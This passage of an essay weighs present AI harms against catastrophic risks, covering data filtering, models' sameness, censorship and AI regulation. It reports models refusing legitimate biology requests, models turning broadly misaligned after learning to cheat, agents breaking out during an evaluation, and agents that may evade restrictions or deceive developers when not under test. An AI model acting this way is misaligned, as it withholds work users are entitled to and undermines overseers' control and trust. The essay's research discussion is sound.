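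The filters aimed at harmful text generally removed text about women at higher rates than text about men, partly because they removed pornography. Among Western women, the occupation they removed most often was pornographic actor. The hate-speech list also matched harmless phrases, and "married to" was among its five most common matches.

The filter that preferred pages like those popular on Reddit removed more mentions of men than of women, but it was poor at identifying harmful text. It discarded 45% of the sentences while keeping 69% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful.

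The pattern is clearer for gender than for origin, since the sexual word list removed post-colonial men less often than Western men. The effect on the balance of the data is also small. The unfiltered samples had about 26.0 mentions of Western women for every 100 of Western men, and the sexual word list would lower that to about 25.5, so most of the imbalance existed before filtering. However, the test covered only people notable enough to have a database entry. It didn't measure the effect on forums where ordinary gay teenagers discuss their lives, and a crude word list would probably do the most damage there.

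Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that filters differ in what they flag as harmful. Only 36% of the sentences flagged by the classifier trained on toxic comments were also flagged by a profanity filter. Two developers could therefore both truthfully claim to have removed toxic text, even if they had removed largely different sentences.

### Keeping a model ignorant of biological threats

Filtering has worked best against specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models to learn general biology but not the parts most relevant to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

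Their pipeline had two stages. A program searched every document for terms on a list and kept those with fewer than two matches, which made up more than 90% of the documents. A classifier trained on nearly 200,000 examples could then review the rest. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word list had caught, which was 8.4% of those in the main part of training and 9.4% in a final part with more scientific text. When they did use the classifier on the final part, it cleared nearly half of the documents the list had caught. If the classifier was right, the strict filter deleted those documents even though they were harmless.

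The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder test in which the model rated each answer separately. On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed.

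When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by further training, the filtered models also resisted more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. This matters most for models that anyone can download and alter, because a developer can't recall them. O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that filtering would stop an attacker with enough money and expertise.

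A filtered model can still use information it is given. When the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer, it answered about as well as an unfiltered model. An agent that can search the web could therefore find much of what its developer left out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible use for this ability in models that stay on a company's own servers, since the company could give approved scientists access to a restricted library and everyone else only the filtered model. They also tried replacing dangerous facts with false ones, but this did not clearly improve on filtering alone.

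Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. A news story about a war might contain one paragraph on a disease outbreak, and a document filter has to keep or delete the whole story. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In the best-performing version, they replaced medical tokens with a blank marker, so the models neither saw them nor learned to predict them.

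The researchers measured the effect by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, when they filtered out individual tokens, an unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth of the computation the filtered model had used. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, with a figure of about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because leading commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments. The token-filtered models often answered medical questions with nonsense, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. They also lost a little knowledge of biology, which is closely related to medicine.

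### Why toxic text can be useful

Removing toxic writing has produced much less clear results. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. Models trained on a larger share of 4chan posts initially produced more toxic text, at least up to a 20% share, but they were also easier to make less toxic afterwards.

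Li and colleagues explain this by how models represent ideas. A model seems to represent many concepts as directions in a space with a great many dimensions, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept,

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*,

where each *v* is a direction of length one. Entanglement is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. On a flat sheet of paper, for example, three lines spread as evenly as possible are 60 degrees apart, which gives each an entanglement of 0.5.

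If a model has seen little abuse, its direction for toxicity may lie close to the direction for something harmless, such as slang, so suppressing abuse would also impair the model's use of harmless slang. In a toy model, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

They then tried several ways of making the real models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes, and training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares models trained with and without 4chan posts. It shows toxicity from 0 to 100 on two standard tests and, in the last column, the average prediction penalty on ordinary text. Lower is better for all three measures.

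| Training text | Later treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Training on answer pairs | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | Training on answer pairs | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

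With weak steering, the model trained partly on 4chan posts was less toxic than the clean model with medium steering, and it lost less of its general ability to predict text. Steering helped less when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data. The result is also less reassuring for a model that people can download and alter, because they can turn the steering off and get back the more toxic version.

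In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found another reason not to rely on deletion. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. After standard safety training, they briefly trained each model on school mathematics, because even harmless extra training like this can weaken safeguards. They then counted how often each one complied with harmful requests.

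A model trained on the unfiltered text complied 38.8% of the time. One trained only on text with a score of 0 complied more often, at 43.8%. When the team added harmful passages that a language model had rewritten with explanations and warnings, the rate fell to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests reduced it to 25.1%, and adding essays on why such requests are wrong reduced it to 20.0%. In a further version, marking harmful passages with a warning tag during pretraining brought the rate to about 8%.

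Maini and colleagues conclude that a model has to encounter harmful material to learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but text with a score of 0 is also a narrower selection of the web, so the loss of variety may have caused part of the five-point rise. The later improvements are larger and harder to attribute to other causes.

Rewriting has its own drawbacks. One of their examples is a web page about a postcard of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. The rewritten version begins with a child asking her mother about an old picture of people hanging from trees. The mother answers kindly, but the opening omits the city, the year and the fact that the victims were Black. Evidence that such rewriting makes a model safer would not show that people should want history softened in this way.

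### Can a model learn misbehaviour from warnings about AI?

Safety researchers and novelists have written a great deal about how an AI might deceive its developers. Some people worry that this writing could help produce the behaviour it describes, an effect called *self-fulfilling misalignment*. A chatbot learns to continue text, so if most of the AIs in its training text are treacherous, it may continue the pattern by acting treacherously itself.

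*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of writing about AI. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more likely to misbehave in tests, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

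*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Learning to cheat on tasks made models misaligned more broadly, as training on insecure code had in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Ordinary safety training made the models behave well in conversation, but they still misbehaved when working as agents. The broader misalignment disappeared when the researchers gave the models documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad. The models had apparently learned from human writing that people who cheat are bad in other ways too, and acted accordingly.

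People can keep writing about the danger, because developers can leave such documents out of training or balance them with others. And if a model can pick up bad behaviour from ordinary text, somebody has to say so before developers will take precautions.

Deleting every story about a rebellious computer might not help much, because other stories, such as a novel about a man trying to survive in a desert, also contain the idea of clinging to life. A sufficiently capable system could also work out for itself that staying in operation is useful. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that they only want to avoid giving the system the impression that deception is what AIs do, not to keep it ignorant of deception. Tice and colleagues' result supports them for small models, but nobody knows whether an early impression would survive the much longer training that turns a large model into a capable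 agent.

Developers also have a reason to keep some of this writing. They increasingly use AI to look for misbehaviour in other AI systems, and a model trained without any text about deception would probably do this poorly.

### Withholding knowledge and shaping behaviour

These experiments don't divide neatly into present harms and catastrophic risks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a different division. They think filtering can withhold precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not what they call propensities, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. A model needs no special information to be rude. The division cuts across the two kinds of harm:

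| | Knowledge | Disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Present harm | A private person's home address | Insulting members of a minority |
| Catastrophic risk | How to make a biological weapon | Deceiving developers to avoid being switched off |

Rathi and Radford's work helps explain why the two columns should differ. They taught their filtered models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The models trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as unfiltered models did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford had expected this to be hard for models that knew so little medicine, but they suggest that the models only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Abuse, by contrast, consists mostly of familiar words, so a model that has never seen them combined into an insult has no obvious sign that something is wrong.

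But the models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, because both were unfamiliar. A developer who wanted to block one dangerous subject but allow research on a related one might therefore be left with a model that could no longer tell them apart.

Both entries under "disposition" also describe improvements from changing the training data. Compliance with harmful requests fell when Maini and colleagues added refusals and moral essays, and misalignment fell when Tice and colleagues added stories of well-behaved AI. These results give modest support for a shared remedy, though it consists more of adding good examples than of removing bad ones.

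The division between knowledge and disposition is still a hypothesis, and O'Brien and colleagues call it speculation. The experiments behind it used different models, texts and tests, which may explain some of the contrast. Removing toxic text also has some benefit, since Li and colleagues' clean model was less toxic than the others before any treatment to reduce toxicity. A better comparison would apply one pipeline to both kinds of text, in the same model, and measure the results before and after the same post-training.

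Whether filtering works may also depend more on how widely something is spread through the data than on whether it counts as knowledge. Detailed virology appears in relatively few documents, so a filter can remove it and leave most of biology intact. Much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming, and a model without it would be useless to the firms that pay for coding assistants. Resnik's argument implies that the association between nurses and women is just as widespread. Political slant probably is too, insofar as it comes from which opinions appear most often and not from a few extreme documents. To filter it out, a developer would first have to define the harm, and people on different sides would disagree about what to delete.

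The two aims can conflict over a single document. During the Second World War, a Japanese army unit known as Unit 731 killed thousands of prisoners, most of them Chinese, in experiments with plague and other diseases. A filter that searches for words about pathogens might delete an article on these crimes. Someone trying to reduce prejudice would want to keep it, because a model that has never read about the murders can't recognise a joke about them as cruel. Token-level filtering might resolve this conflict by hiding the technical passages and keeping the account of what happened to the victims.

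## Would a world with only harmless data be worth having?

Even if developers could filter data so well that AI systems read and wrote nothing harmful, some people would not want the result. One objection is that such a world would be dull, because removing the harm would also remove satire, tragedy, dissent and surprise. Another is that it would be oppressive, because somebody would have to define harm and impose that definition on everyone else.

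People tend to make these objections together, but either could be right without the other. Culture could become dull without any censor if everybody freely chose the same bland chatbot, and a government that banned only criticism of itself could still leave its citizens plenty of exciting novels. The argument has no standard statement, and its parts come from a novel, a Victorian essay and some recent experiments.

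### Tragedy and satire

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the rulers have abolished war and grief by conditioning people from infancy and giving them a pleasant drug. They have also locked away Shakespeare's plays. Mustapha Mond, one of the rulers, explains that nobody could write *Othello* any more, because tragedy needs an unstable society and his is stable. A visitor who grew up outside this society claims the right to be unhappy.

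But Mond's society got rid of suffering itself, whereas using only harmless data would just get rid of harmful text. A tragedy depicts harm without doing any, so a definition of harmless data that separated describing cruelty from encouraging it would keep *King Lear*, even though Gloucester loses his eyes in it.

Satire is harder to keep in a harmless dataset, because it often sets out to hurt its target. In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift suggested that poor Irish families sell their babies as food, to shame the people who had let these families starve. A filter that scored his sentences for harm one by one would delete most of the essay. Dissent is even harder to keep, because a speech against an unjust government may be right and also start a riot.

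### Do models already write alike?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and had each model answer every request 50 times. They turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and compared two answers *u* and *v* by

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

The similarity score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the 25 models reported in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

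A similarity of 0.8 is hard to judge without a comparison. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same question will be more similar than that. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

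Neither study measured how people answer the same requests. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so the models may share our habits. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human volunteers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared six models' work with 1,477 maths problems from a published school curriculum and 3,021 comments on pupils' essays by 61 experienced teachers. Overall, the models' texts were 78% more alike in wording than the human ones and 51% more alike in meaning. Among the teachers' comments, 48% asked only for a mechanical fix, such as correcting a spelling, compared with 73% of the models'. When asked for variety, the models mostly reworded the same kinds of exercise.

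This is good evidence that models narrow what they produce, but it doesn't show that avoiding harm is the reason, since an unusual algebra problem isn't harmful. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the sameness back to pretraining. They taught a pretrained model to follow instructions using about a thousand examples, none of which contained the metaphors they planned to test. The model still favoured certain comparisons for four of the five topics. When they added an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model ignored it and chose a river in 48% of its answers. It took five to seven copies of the example before the model adopted the sandwich comparison, whereas one extra example was enough to make an already popular comparison more popular. If this is typical, a model would still be rather repetitive after its developer removed every safety rule.

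### Stories without conflict

Post-training can make the narrowing worse, and in fiction it seems to remove some of what Huxley's visitor would miss. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had one open model, at four stages of its training, continue the beginnings of 3,023 *New Yorker* short stories. A classifier then labelled the main emotion in each sentence. The table gives approximate shares.

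| Emotion in the sentence | Human authors | Model after pretraining | Model after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The pretrained model wrote more melodrama than people do, and post-training reduced it to far below the human level. Sadness stayed fairly stable after the first stage of post-training, so the finished model could still write about loss. Post-training mostly removed conflict between people.

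Li and colleagues don't know which part of post-training caused this. Raters may prefer conventional stories, or the many businesslike examples in the training data may affect the fiction. They also haven't asked readers whether the continuations feel flat.

Automated grading may also make models' fiction dull. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) reports that leading models scored between 81 and 84 points on a popular test of creative writing, while three collections of human stories, including those from *The New Yorker*, scored between 44 and 78. The test rewards fluent prose and complete plots but not tension, and the models' stories became predictable well before the end. A developer who trained a model to score well on such a test would get dull fiction through an ordinary proxy failure, even without trying to prevent any harm.

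The best evidence that safety training itself makes fiction duller comes from how models play villains. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 18 versions of leading models to play 800 characters from existing stories, and had language models deduct points for out-of-character behavior. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral heroes to 2.62 for villains, with most of the drop between flawed but good characters (3.14) and selfish ones (2.71). In one scene, two ancient rulers were supposed to manipulate each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats instead.

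Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models not to deceive. But they compared different finished models, not the same model before and after that training. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) offers another explanation, that stories with kind, cooperative characters already dominate human writing. Only 2.6% of the characters in the villain study's collection were villains, which gives this explanation some support. Both causes could contribute.

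### Needless refusals

A model can also be dull in a more practical way, by refusing to help. *RefusalBench* (2026) put the same questions about biological research to a range of models, and their refusal rates ran from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the requests written to represent legitimate research. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these harmless requests but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so greater risk can't explain its extra refusals.

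Developers have the most reason for caution in biology, and these rates would be misleading for recipes or homework. Models also differ too widely for anyone to say that safety requires such rates. In July 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model while still responding harmlessly to most harmful requests. But the trade-off remains. On programming tasks related to hacking, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more harmless ones.

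### Harmlessness as a goal and as a limit

A simple calculation shows why developers can't aim only to minimise harm. Suppose a developer can release one of three systems and can score the benefit and harm of each.

| System | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 10 | 1 |
| Open | 12 | 4 |

If the developer only wants to minimize harm, the best system is the one that refuses everything. However much the careful system improves, it can at best tie, and only if it causes no harm at all.

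Suppose the developer now maximises benefit − *w* × harm, where *w* is the number of units of benefit worth giving up to avoid one unit of harm. The refusing system scores 0, the careful one 10 − *w*, and the open one 12 − 4*w*. The careful system beats the refusing one when *w* is less than 10, and it beats the open one when 10 − *w* > 12 − 4*w*, which means *w* is more than 2/3. People who put *w* at 1 and people who put it at 9 disagree sharply about how bad harm is, but they would all choose the careful system.

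The usual reply to the dullness objection is that harmlessness should be a limit rather than a goal. The developer looks for the most beneficial system whose harm does not exceed some ceiling. With a ceiling of 2, that is again the careful system, but with a ceiling of zero it is the one that refuses everything. Demanding *only* harmless data sets the ceiling at zero, so the reply works only for people who accept some harm.

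A ceiling near zero makes more sense for catastrophes. Suppose the careful system also had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with a harm of 100 million. That would add 100 to its expected harm, and with *w* at 1 its score would fall from 9 to −91. The developer should then refuse the requests that create the danger, even if this hinders some legitimate scientists. But those requests are a tiny part of what people ask for, and culture would lose very little if no chatbot could explain how to spread plague. The dullness objection is much stronger against treating rude jokes and painful history in the same way. Putting insults and biological weapons under one heading, harmful data, makes it easy to apply a rule designed for weapons to jokes.

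### Who defines harm?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others, never just for his own good. He did not infer that society should suppress harmful opinions. A newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, he wrote, but the police may punish a man who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, because there the same opinion is likely to get someone hurt at once.

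Mill's case against censorship applies even to well-meaning censors. The opinion they suppress may be true, and they can rule this out only by assuming that they are infallible. It may be partly true and supply what the accepted view lacks. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it will forget why they believe the truth.

Ball and Hackemann (2026) give a recent version of this worry in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. They argue that the methods for making models safe work equally well for any purpose. A classifier learns whatever label its examples carry, so a team that can remove bomb-making instructions can remove an account of a massacre by changing the examples.

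The paper compares the stages at which a developer can intervene. Filtering the training data takes the most money and expertise but has the deepest effect. Post-training costs less but has a shallower effect. Controls on a running model, such as hidden instructions or a program that checks each answer, cost the least and have the shallowest effect.

Their main evidence comes from China, where rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". The regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists from the *Financial Times* watched the model Yi-large write an answer critical of President Xi and then replace it with a refusal, so they could tell that something had been removed. If the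 company had filtered the criticism out of the training data, the model might have given a fluent but incomplete answer that aroused no suspicion.

The censorship also spreads to models whose makers never intended it. Western models tend to give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available in that script. Private owners can exert similar influence, and Ball and Hackemann cite Musk's attempt to correct Grok.

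Since all alignment suppresses something, Ball and Hackemann need to say when it becomes misuse. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. The Chinese refusal lists clearly count as misuse. The second criterion is less clear, because most companies decide privately how their models behave and profit from the result. Ball and Hackemann admit that countries draw the line between free speech and hate speech differently.

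Alignment methods don't create the wish to censor, since governments censored newspapers and search engines long before anyone aligned a chatbot. A government can also simply ban foreign models, as China has done, but a ban deprives the country of a useful tool. Good alignment methods let the government reduce that loss by keeping a chatbot that writes software and never mentions Tiananmen Square.

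Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, since unaligned systems can help criminals and have already been involved in reported suicides. They propose that companies disclose their methods at least to independent auditors, that researchers build tests that can detect suppressed information without a company's cooperation, and that many competing models remain on the market.

They also discuss a more radical view, that jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) are a kind of insurance for freedom, like the software people use to get round internet censorship. This brings the oppression objection into direct conflict with preventing catastrophe, because engineers can't build a safeguard that dissidents can break but terrorists can't.

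### Cautious models in a lively society

Society doesn't have to become more cautious because an AI model is. People can still read Swift, perform *Othello* and insult their governments without a chatbot's help, and some systems, such as a hospital's booking system, don't need to write satire. This argument holds as long as most writing doesn't pass through AI systems. But a Reuters survey cited by Ball and Hackemann found that the share of people in six countries who used generative AI each week rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025.

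Writers may also have no individual reason to resist, because each could gain from using AI even if readers got less variety. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which help from AI made individual stories better but also more alike. In *IDEAFix* (2026), prompting models for inventive ideas made individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas as a whole stayed alike.

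Another reply is that different systems can serve different people. A novelist could choose GLM-4.6, which scored highest for villains, and a school could choose something milder. Developers already offer different versions to handle dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a model that the company released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards in subjects such as biology and hacking, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Users can also get some variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%, although the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

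Having a choice of models helps less than it seems to if the models resemble each other. Models differ enormously in what they refuse, but Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that they differ much less in what they write. Choice also doesn't help in a country that permits only one kind of model. And someone has to decide who gets the less restricted version. A company that offers it only to approved institutions may be right about the danger, but it also gains some of a censor's power.

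### A permanent dull world

Most versions of the objection assume that the harmless world would last. A dull decade would be a loss, but people could recover from it. The danger is *entrenchment*, in which one set of values becomes so secure that nobody can revise it.

In 1835, a mob in Charleston, South Carolina, broke into the post office and burned pamphlets calling for the abolition of slavery. The postmaster general then let southern postmasters withhold such mail. Slaveholders considered the pamphlets dangerous, fearing they might start a revolt. An AI filter trained on their judgments at the time would have removed the strongest evidence that those judgments were wrong. Any filter that removes dissent makes its own mistakes harder to discover.

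Some safety researchers already count a permanent world of this kind as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), includes permanent stagnation among existential risks, because humanity would survive but never reach its potential. By this definition, an AI system that kept everyone safe, placid and unable to change their minds would cause an existential catastrophe.

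This answers one form of the objection, the accusation that people who worry about extinction would be content with Huxley's world as long as everyone survived. They can reply that preventing such a world is part of their job.

Accepting this also means accepting the objection that being harmless is not enough to make a world good, since a world without injuries can still be a catastrophe. Defenders could count stagnation as a harm, but then they could no longer measure harm by looking for dangerous or hurtful text. A filter that deleted every insult and every political quarrel might cause harm in this wider sense. To apply the definition, they would also need to explain what people's potential is for. Mustapha Mond would say that his citizens are happy and have lost nothing they want. Anyone who disagrees has to argue that freedom, art or the search for truth matters even for people who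 have learned not to miss it, and a list of harmful documents can't settle that.

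## Can the same laws and institutions deal with both?

A law can make companies test their systems, admit inspectors or pay for damage even if nobody agrees on what a perfect AI system would be like, so regulation is a good place to look for a shared remedy. Three law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), argued in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, published on the legal website Lawfare, that present harms and catastrophic risks each strengthen the case for the same broad regulation. It would cover AI at every stage, from design to the adjustments developers make after release.

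Their argument is partly practical. In *red teaming*, testers try to make a model misbehave. They may find toxic answers, and they also learn how easily someone could manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. A government that screened models for today's harms would also have a better chance of catching a much more dangerous model later. It could also amend existing laws instead of writing new ones.

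Tokson and colleagues also argue that fear of catastrophe may win over people who don't usually worry about discrimination or privacy, and that a movement that can't agree on why AI is dangerous is unlikely to get any law passed.

American states have since passed many laws without that agreement. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. They complain that the media call all of these "AI legislation", whether the bills concern faked videos, biased decisions or rogue systems. Most of the prominent laws follow one of two tracks described in National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course*. Some regulate the safety of the most advanced models, and others regulate particular uses, such as chatbot companions. So the political argument was too pessimistic about whether laws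 would pass, though the laws that passed are narrower than it predicted.

### Six instruments compared

Whether the same laws and institutions can deal with both present harms and catastrophic risks depends on the policy instrument. The table compares how six instruments would work against a biased hiring tool and against an AI agent that escapes its developer's control.

| Instrument | Biased hiring tool | Loss of control |
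|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Works well if the auditor can see who applied and who was chosen | Useful, but can easily miss rare or hidden misbehaviour |
| Incident report | Weak, because no single rejection reveals the bias | Works for near misses that the developer notices |
| Test before release | Helps, but results may differ at each employer | Helps, but an agent can escape before release |
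| Liability | Works if applicants discover the bias and can prove it | Works for limited damage, not for damage beyond what the company can pay |
| Individual redress | Helps people who know about the decision and ask | Helps after a small incident, but nobody can claim it after extinction |
| Computing-power threshold | Misses nearly every such tool | Catches the largest models, but not capable ones trained cheaply |

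Audits may be the best candidate for a shared remedy, but auditors need very different evidence for the two problems. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the tool shortlists 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, and American regulators have traditionally treated anything below 80% as a warning sign. To see whether chance could explain the gap of nine percentage points, an auditor calculates its standard error, the typical size of a random difference:

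√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019.

The gap is more than four times that, so it almost certainly isn't due to chance. The auditor still has to check whether the men and women were equally qualified, but an ordinary month's records at a large employer could be enough to start.

If an auditor runs an agent 1,000 times and it never tries to get round its restrictions, the agent may still do so in use. When the chance of an attempt is *p* in each run, the chance of *n* runs without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The auditor can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.3%. If customers then ran the agent a million times a day, it could still make nearly 3,000 attempts daily. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million runs without an attempt, assuming the agent behaves the same way when it recognises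 a test.

Auditors of present harms and auditors of catastrophic risks both need access that companies may not want to give. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, draws on his time at Twitter, where he co-founded a team on the ethics of machine learning. Social media companies began letting outside researchers see internal data, but no US law guaranteed this access, so the companies could withdraw it. Belli argues that European and Californian AI rules still rely mainly on companies assessing themselves. A legal right of access would help both kinds of auditor, though they would look for different things.

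Incident reports suit loss of control better than they suit bias. A break-in by an AI system happens at a particular time, and somebody can describe it. With bias in hiring, a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, and the employer may not recognise an incident until someone adds up the figures for all applicants.

Reporting laws can also fail to cover near misses. California's law counts loss of control as a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a duty to report it would probably have depended on the rule on deception.

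That break-in also shows a limit of testing before release, because OpenAI's agents got out during an internal evaluation. A rule that applied only when a company put a model on sale would have come too late. With hiring software, problems more often appear after release. A developer may test a tool on a national sample and find it fair, but an employer may then get unfair results by using it on different applicants or with different settings.

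Liability gives companies too little reason to be careful about either present harms or catastrophic risks. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2,000 people, each of whom loses $50,000, and one in 50 finds out and wins in court. The company pays $2 million for $100 million of damage. Group lawsuits can narrow this gap. In May 2025 an American judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to proceed together against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applications.

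A catastrophe may cause more damage than the company responsible can pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is only $100 million, and an owner who cared only about money would refuse to spend $200 million to remove the risk. Insurers can't cover the rest either. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (AI as Normal Technology) points out that the Lloyd's insurance market does not cover severe state-backed cyberattacks, because the losses could far exceed what insurers can absorb.

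Computing thresholds are the least shareable of the six. Training a model takes roughly

*C* ≈ 6 · *N* · *D*

arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and *D* is the amount of data it processes. A simple hiring model with 1,000 such numbers, trained by going through a million old applications 100 times, would need about 6 × 10¹¹ operations. The European Union's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models is 10²⁵, about 17 trillion times as much. Even the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained for their filtering experiments, at about 2.3 × 10²², fall more than 400 times short.

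A computation threshold makes more sense for loss of control, because the models trained with the most computation tend to be the most capable. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods become more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using about a ninth as many, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover the newer model.

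### Europe's two tracks

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 tries to deal with both kinds of harm in one law. One part regulates AI by how it is used, so software that screens job applications or assesses whether someone can repay a loan counts as high-risk, however small it is. Its developer has to check the training data for bias, keep technical records and ensure that people can oversee the system. Most developers can certify their own compliance. Anyone seriously affected by such a system can ask the organisation using it for an explanation.

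Another part of the Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. If training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act's definitions come close to a single framing. Systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights as well as to public safety. One passage of the preamble mentions both models that copy themselves and models that cause harmful discrimination. A "serious incident" can be a death, a breakdown of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

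The gap between the two parts' start dates has nevertheless widened. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026, but the Union postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. European applicants can still use older laws on equal treatment and data protection, but for now they have to prove discrimination without the records the Act would have made developers keep.

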